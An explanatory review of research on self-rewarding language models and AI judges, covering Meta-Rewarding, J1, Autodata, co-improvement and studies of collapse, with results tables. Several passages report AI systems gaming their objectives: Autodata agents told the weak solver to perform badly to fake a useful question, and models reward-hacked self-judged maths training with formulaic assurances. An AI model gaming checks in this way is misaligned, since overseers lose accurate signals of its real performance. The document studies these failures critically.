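The case for Meta-Rewarding depends on the model becoming a better judge, which the researchers measured in three ways. In the first test, GPT-4 picked the better response in each of 170 pairs, and the model tried to match its choices. In the second, the model picked the best and worst of seven of its own responses, and GPT-4 checked whether it agreed. The third used human rankings from Open Assistant.

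| Judge's agreement | Original model | After the judging examples | Self-rewarding, iteration 4 | Meta-Rewarding, iteration 2 | Meta-Rewarding, iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4, on pairs GPT-4 had ranked | 55.95% | 51.48% | 52.97% | 55.05% | 57.44% |
| With GPT-4, on the judge's own best and worst | 55.80% | 61.66% | 64.44% | 61.57% | 64.50% |
| With human rankings | 62.81% | 63.20% | 61.48% | 66.64% | 62.96% |

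On the 170 pairs, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 only 1.5 points more often than the original model had, a difference of two or three pairs. Guessing would score 50%. The gain is larger when measured from 51.48%, the score at the start of the iterations, but with so few pairs each figure has a sampling error of almost four points. On the self-chosen pairs, the two methods finished level, although Meta-Rewarding had been well ahead after the second iteration. Agreement with people peaked in the second iteration, then fell back to its starting level. The researchers attribute this to the model's own responses becoming less like the human-written ones in the test.

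The meta-judge got worse with training. At first it preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time, but after one iteration it did so 98% of the time. When two judgments gave the same score, it picked the one shown first 88% of the time, up from 48%. Training on such preferences teaches the judge to give high scores regardless of the response. After two iterations, its average score for responses written by the original Llama had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which leaves little room to tell a good response from a very good one.

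The researchers trained the judge only in the first two iterations and used only pairs of responses in the last two. They say that the meta-judge's position bias hindered further improvement in the third iteration. They also suggest replacing the five-point scale with more detailed scores or direct comparisons. A more basic problem is that nothing in the procedure checks the meta-judge. Its preferences come from the same model as the judgments it compares, and a fourth role added to supervise it would also be unchecked.

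### Judges trained on pairs with a known answer

A month later, the group published *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), a way of training a judge without relying on the model's opinion to decide which response is better. The method builds pairs in which one response is deliberately worse. A model answers a user's request, then writes a related but different request and answers that one. If the original request was how to keep basil alive over the winter, the second response might explain how to dry it, which is a poor response to the original request even if it is well written.

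The judge compares the two responses 15 times, writing out its reasoning before each verdict. The researchers keep one judgment that picked the intended winner, or drop the pair if none did. They then fine-tune the original model on these judgments and use the fine-tuned model to produce judgments for the next iteration. The process needs no human preference labels, though people wrote the 20,582 requests and the starting model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had already been trained to follow instructions.

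On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners, the judge's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five iterations. Training on human-labelled pairs instead gave at most 87.0%. But agreement with human judgments on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. GPT-4 scored 79.1%, so there may have been little room for improvement. The way the training pairs are built is probably another reason. The judge learns from them to notice when a response answers the wrong question, which is a different skill from spotting a false statement or choosing between two decent answers.

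In 2025, the group concentrated on judges that reason at length before they decide. It trained EvalPlanner, the earlier of two such judges, with DPO. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same 22,000 pairs but switched to reinforcement learning. The judge attempts each comparison several times and earns a reward when it picks the right response, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that comparison. To counter position bias, the researchers also tested a stricter reward, given only if the judge picks the right response in both orders. Most of the pairs came from the altered-request method, and 5,000 came from mathematics problems, where the rejected response had failed to reach the known answer.

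The researchers gave the judge only a starting prompt for how to reason. During training it learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses against it. The 70-billion-parameter version of J1 scored 69.6% on PPE, a large benchmark for judges, compared with 67.9% for EvalPlanner and 65.8% for the Llama model it started from. Nearly all of the improvement over Llama was on questions with checkable answers, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. On pairs ranked by human preference, it rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. As with Wang and colleagues' judge, training improved recognition of responses known to be worse much more than prediction of what people like.

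### Autodata

Autodata, first posted in June 2026, applies judges to the training questions themselves. Synthetic questions are often too easy or too hard to teach a model much. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, have an AI agent write questions, test them and revise them until they are useful. The agent directs four other models:

- a challenger, which writes a question and a marking scheme based on a source such as a research paper
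- a weak solver, usually the model that will later train on the questions
- a strong solver, which should be able to answer them
- a judge, which marks both solvers' answers and reports back

For questions about computer science papers, the agent accepts a question only if the strong solver averages at least 65%, the weak one scores below 50% and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise it tells the challenger what went wrong and asks for a new question. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and most rejected questions were too easy for the weak solver.

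Legal questions had the opposite problem. The weak solver often scored zero on every attempt, which gives reinforcement learning no signal. Here the judge decided case by case whether a question was suitable, without fixed thresholds. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 2,800 of the resulting questions, scored 0.441 on an outside legal benchmark. The same model scored 0.377 after training on ordinary synthetic questions and 0.280 before training. The untrained strong solver, with 397 billion parameters, scored 0.404. GPT-5 graded the benchmark answers, while a different model supplied the rewards in training, so the gain can't simply reflect the training judge's preferences.

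Some agents cheated by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, instead of finding a question it couldn't answer. This met the measured goal of a gap between the solvers without producing a useful question. Kulikov and colleagues restricted what the agents could do, which they say only partly solved the problem. They also found that some questions tested specific numbers from a paper rather than general reasoning.

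At the end of their paper, they argue that removing people completely from the training of current models is unlikely to be desirable, partly because data matters so much for safe behaviour. They name "co-improvement" as a main direction for the group's future research. The paper's July 2026 version lists Weston as a member of FAIR at Meta.

### Co-improvement

The term comes from *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a position paper published that December. Jakob Foerster is also at FAIR and is another co-author of Autodata. Weston and Foerster argue that fully autonomous self-improvement is neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence. They propose that researchers instead build AI systems designed to do AI research with people, from choosing problems to designing experiments and analysing errors.

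This is a marked change of emphasis from 17 months earlier, when *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* concluded that self-improvement without human feedback was a promising way to align models more capable than people. Weston and Foerster give general reasons for their position, such as the risks of misuse and misalignment and the immaturity of current AI, rather than a particular result on self-rewarding. They do not reject the earlier methods, and they describe synthetic data and language models as judges as standard components of leading models.

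Weston and Foerster argue that human researchers and AI working together should find the next major advance sooner. In their account, major advances in the field have usually combined new data with a new method, as when human-labelled instructions and RLHF produced today's assistants, and people needed many failed attempts to find those combinations. AI can't yet do this alone, but its strengths differ from those of human researchers. Weston and Foerster add that AI systems became good at coding because developers worked on coding specifically. They expect AI to improve at research collaboration in the same way, and propose new benchmarks and training data for it.

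The safety argument is that an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal, such as a version of "solving AI" that leaves out human needs. People who take part in every step have more chances to notice this and change direction, and they would understand more of what the system has learned. Weston and Foerster still expect the process to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so they disagree with advocates of self-improvement mainly about how to get there.

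The paper includes a table of the different kinds of self-improvement and their unsolved problems. These are the entries closest to the group's own work:

| Kind of self-improvement | Example | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the model's own output | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Computing cost, reward hacking, drift away from human reasoning |
| Creating its own tasks | Self-Instruct | Quality, correctness and diversity of the tasks; whether gains carry over to real ones |
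| Judging or rewarding itself | Self-rewarding, Constitutional AI | Keeping the rewards in line with human values; checking that the model's judgments are reliable |

The meta-judge's biases illustrate how hard it is to get a model to judge itself reliably. The later judges did better when the correct verdict was known in advance, but a correct verdict is hardest to establish for questions of value, on which people disagree.

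The position paper contains no experiment comparing the speed or safety of the two routes. In *Import AI 437*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He wondered whether the researchers proposing it, seeing automated AI research approaching, were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", and answered "Perhaps."

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, raises a more detailed version of this doubt, though he does not discuss co-improvement by name. He agrees that human involvement seems essential to good decisions. But he argues that if self-improvement takes off, it may move too fast for people to follow, or require judgments too complex for them to make, even if the AI tries to help. People might keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI assures them that the steps are safe. He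 compares this to a judge deciding on bail who may never dare to overrule an opaque program that labels the defendant high-risk.

Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, so their claim about speed is strongest while human researchers still contribute something the AI lacks. Once researchers no longer contribute anything extra, waiting for them to understand and approve each step would slow the work, and safety would be a laboratory's only reason to accept the delay.

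## How other researchers received and tested self-rewarding

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, and other groups soon tested and modified the method. Researchers have since extended it to models that process images as well as text, as Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*.

AI judges are widely used in training, as Weston and Foerster note. Self-rewarding is a narrower case in which the model being trained is also the judge, so the judge changes during training, whereas Constitutional AI uses a fixed preference model. DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comes closer to self-rewarding. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) write in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that it is rewarded based on the results of checking its own work. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable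 rewards, such as a match with a known answer.) But they group it with methods for tasks such as mathematical proofs, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The difference in difficulty is smaller for everyday advice.

The main objection to the loop is that the same model serves as actor and judge, so it makes the same mistakes in both roles. If the model has wrongly learned that basil survives frost, some of its responses will contain this error, and it will give those responses high scores when it judges them. Training then makes such responses more likely, and the trained model becomes the next judge.

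### Unreliable preference pairs

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tested whether small models can rank their own responses reliably. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of roughly 7 billion parameters on about 3,400 human-written examples, then ran two rounds of self-rewarding on prompts drawn largely from five sets of test questions. The model wrote five responses to each prompt. In the main experiments, the researchers ranked these responses by the reward that DPO implies, which measures how much more probable a response has become since the start. They did not ask the model to score responses against a marking scheme, because models of this size judge poorly when prompted to do so. With a prompted judge, average accuracy started to fall in the first round of self-training.

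| Average accuracy on five tests | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3, outside reward | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Llama-2, self-rewarding | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama-2, outside reward | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

Self-rewarding barely changed Llama-3's score and lowered Llama-2's by nine points. An outside reward, which combined a specialised reward model with the tests' answer labels, raised Llama-2's score by ten points. So Llama-2 could learn a good deal from its own responses when the outside reward ranked them.

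The models' own rankings were also unstable. When two successive versions of Llama-3 ranked the same five responses to a prompt, they agreed on both the best and the worst for 3% of prompts in the first comparison and 12% in the second. Random rankings would agree on both 5% of the time.

CREAM uses this instability as a warning sign. The current model and its predecessor both rank the responses, and their average agreement becomes a number C between 0 and 1. The loss is then

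L = C × L_DPO(chosen over rejected) + (1 − C) × L_DPO(rejected over chosen)

With C = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With C = 0.7, the loss for a pair is smallest when the model gives the chosen response a 70% probability of being preferred, so training no longer pushes the model towards certainty. This helped Llama-3 and stopped Llama-2 from deteriorating, but it recovered little of the gain from the outside reward. One reason may be that C is an average over all prompts, so it softens every pair equally, however doubtful the ranking. Two versions of a model can also rank a pair the same wrong way. Even with CREAM, the models ranked no more than about 70% of pairs correctly.

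The implied reward and the judge's score come from the same model, so ideally they should agree. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared them over three rounds of self-rewarding with Mistral-7B. The two signals disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The judge seems to have been the weaker of the two. On RewardBench it picked the better response only about half the time, no better than guessing, while the judge in the instruction-tuned version of the model was right about 60% of the time.

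That instruction-tuned version also shows what length can do to the headline result:

| Mistral-7B-Instruct, self-rewarding | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Mean response length (characters) | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The raw win rate rose by 12 points and the length-controlled rate by half a point. Yuan and colleagues had reported only raw win rates, and their models' responses had grown longer by a similar amount.

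Zhou and colleagues then trained only on pairs where the two signals agreed, and added a term to the loss that pulls the signals together. The length-controlled win rate of the instruction-tuned model rose from 22.1% to 35.0%. The plain Mistral-7B rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with the 15.9% it reached with a strong outside reward model. The method also penalises length and averages over four judging prompts. Removing any one component in the last round reduced that round's 6.4-point gain by at most 2.5 points.

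### Responses that grow alike

A judge that ranks correctly can still run out of useful pairs. As the model improves, its worst response to a prompt improves too, and DPO learns from the difference between the two. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, is

∇L = −β (1 − σ(z)) × [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

where z is the difference in implied rewards. The bracket compares the change that would make the chosen response more probable with the change that would do the same for the rejected one. If the responses are nearly the same, the two changes cancel.

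Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds of training Llama-3.1-8B. To counter this, they have the current and initial models write seven responses each in every round, and the current model scores all fourteen. The worst of the fourteen becomes the rejected response, and the current model's best becomes the chosen one. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen response, it replaces it. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

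The table gives each method's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the evaluator. Temporal self-rewarding ran for two rounds and the ordinary method for four, because each temporal round trains two models.

| Model | Start | Self-rewarding | Temporal self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |

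Most of the improvement came from the old rejected responses. Using them alone for four rounds raised the 8B model's win rate to 25.7%. The researchers argue that the vanishing gradient makes ordinary self-rewarding collapse, but in their own experiments the ordinary method still improved the 8B model's win rate in every round. The 3B model gained almost nothing from either method, which fits the finding that weak models make poor judges. Both methods did better when the researchers replaced the 8B model's own judgments with those of a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, but a 6-billion-parameter judge made little difference.

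### Judging mathematics step by step

The 2024 model had gained little in mathematics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, give two reasons: a single score gives too little information about a long solution, and models compare two candidates more consistently than they assign scores. In their method, the model proposes six versions of the next step and compares them in pairs. The step with the most wins and the one with the fewest form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the winner. If all six tie, the model goes back a step.

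They ran this method and the original on two versions of Qwen2.5-Math, using six tests. Two of the tests are competitions with only 30 and 40 problems, so the last column excludes them.

| | Average before self-training | Average after three rounds | Change | Change on the four larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original method | 51.9% | 53.1% | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| 7B, step by step | 51.3% | 55.7% | +4.4 | +2.6 |
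| 72B, original method | 57.1% | 55.8% | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| 72B, step by step | 55.9% | 60.6% | +4.7 | +1.3 |

Step-by-step judging did better at both sizes, but much of its lead came from the small competitions. The original method's apparent decline at 72B also came from them. Most of that decline happened in the last round and amounted to about six problems.

The judge's training also relied heavily on outside data and models. To make the seed data, the researchers trained a separate model on a dataset of labelled solution steps, used it to find good and bad steps, and had OpenAI's o1 write the judgments. They kept only the judgments on which the two models agreed. The experiment therefore shows that a judge trained with this help can keep supplying useful pairs for three rounds, but not whether a model could learn to judge steps without it.

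### What the theory guarantees

Fu and colleagues describe their guarantees for iterated self-rewarding as the first rigorous ones. They define the self-reward of a response as its log-probability, log π(y|x), so the model gets a higher reward for responses it was already more likely to give. Their theorems do not cover a judge that scores responses against a rubric.

For this reward they first prove a limit on what a single round can do. If the initial model spreads its probability thinly over many responses, there are problems on which any such algorithm will often fail. They then bound the failure rate after T rounds with n examples each:

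P[π_T(y*|x) ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ 1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here y* is the final model's most likely response, and failure means that the model gives y* a probability of at most 1 − δ. κ₀ measures how thinly the initial model spreads its probability. c is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives to its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest margin between the most likely response and the second most likely. The proof assumes that c and γ are positive and that the class of models considered contains the ideal solution. The ≲ sign omits constants and logarithmic factors.

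Fu and colleagues attribute self-rewarding's success to the shrinking second term, which makes the effect of a poor start fade exponentially. But c covers the initial model too, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. This means the second term is never larger than the first, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The bound is also very loose for long responses. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, and the bound is uninformative unless n is in the tens of trillions.

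More importantly, the guarantee concerns confidence rather than accuracy. A model that gives a wrong birthplace 60% of the time would satisfy it by learning to give that same answer 99% of the time. The theorem applies most directly to short answers and simple models. Fu and colleagues work out the case of linear softmax models, which are far simpler than language models, and leave full transformers to future work.

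### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

He and colleagues ran experiments on confidence rewards and majority voting, in which a response earns a reward if its final answer matches the most common answer among several attempts. They explicitly exclude self-rewarding with a judge. This exclusion matters because the model doesn't evaluate anything under either reward they tested, whereas a judge can in principle reject the model's most common answer.

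Their analysis describes the same movement towards certainty as Fu and colleagues' theorem, but treats it as a danger. If the majority answer has probability p, fully optimising for one round's reward would raise it to

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80% and then 92%, whether or not it is correct. Actual training achieves only part of that increase in each round.

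Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. When the reward came from majority voting, the model at first kept pace with one trained using the correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Five such rewards and many training settings produced the same pattern, and even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided collapse, apparently because the model changed much less.

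A judge can fail in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base solve school maths problems, then asked the same model, "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on known answers. Much longer training led to clear reward hacking, in which accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the answer many times with empty assurances that it must be right.

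Adding three other models as judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the actor found phrases that most of the judges accepted. Giving the judge the correct answers to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with answers to 1%, accuracy fell only slightly. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of problem, so the 1% figure may not carry over to tasks where correct answers are harder to define.

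Self-checking also worked better on tasks where answers are easy to check. He and colleagues had two small Qwen models build arithmetic expressions that reach a target number and then verify their own results. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, then recovered, and the models continued to improve. But a version without instruction training succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, while its instruction-trained counterpart succeeded with both.

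### Self-reward fidelity

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested how accurate a model's judgments must be for self-rewarding to work. They define self-reward fidelity as the average agreement between the model's reward r and an independent reward o, both between 0 and 1, on responses that the model itself writes:

fidelity = average of 1 − |o(x, y) − r(x, y)|

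When both rewards are simple yes/no verdicts, this is the share of responses on which they match. GPT-5 supplied the independent verdicts.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B trained for three rounds on questions about safety. Its initial fidelity was 84.8%, and GPT-5 approved 89.9% of its responses. The researchers then lowered the fidelity by randomly flipping some of the model's correct verdicts.

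| Initial fidelity | Change in approved responses after three rounds (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no flips) | +2.3 |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| about 76% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

The threshold is a range, from about 80% down to 72%, over which improvement turned into decline. Far below that, training collapsed. The range differs between models and tasks, so these figures can't serve as a general safety limit. The verdicts were also flipped at random, while a real judge's errors tend to follow a pattern that the actor can learn to exploit, such as a preference for long responses.

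High fidelity can be misleading, too. GPT-5 approved 89.9% of the initial responses, so a judge that approved everything would have had a fidelity of about 90%, higher than the real judge's, even though it could not tell a better response from a worse one. Measuring fidelity also requires an independent judge, which self-rewarding was supposed to make unnecessary.

In the same study's most direct test of the main objection, the researchers repeated the training with a judge frozen at the start. At 72.1% fidelity, the first round was the same in both versions and did little harm. Over the next two rounds, the share of approved responses fell by 12.8 points when the judge kept changing and by 0.1 points when it was frozen. Most of the damage therefore came from the judge getting worse along with the actor. Rentschler and Roberts had found little difference between a frozen and a changing judge,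 but they had not added errors to the judge's verdicts.

Zhu and colleagues also found that changes to the training prompts alone can make self-rewards unreliable enough to cause a collapse. Even without such changes, Llama-3.2-3B's share of approved responses fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in ordinary self-rewarding, while the three larger models they tested remained stable or improved. To counter this, the researchers weakened the parts of each training update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 sample responses. With this change, the 3B model finished at 84.4%, still below where it had started.
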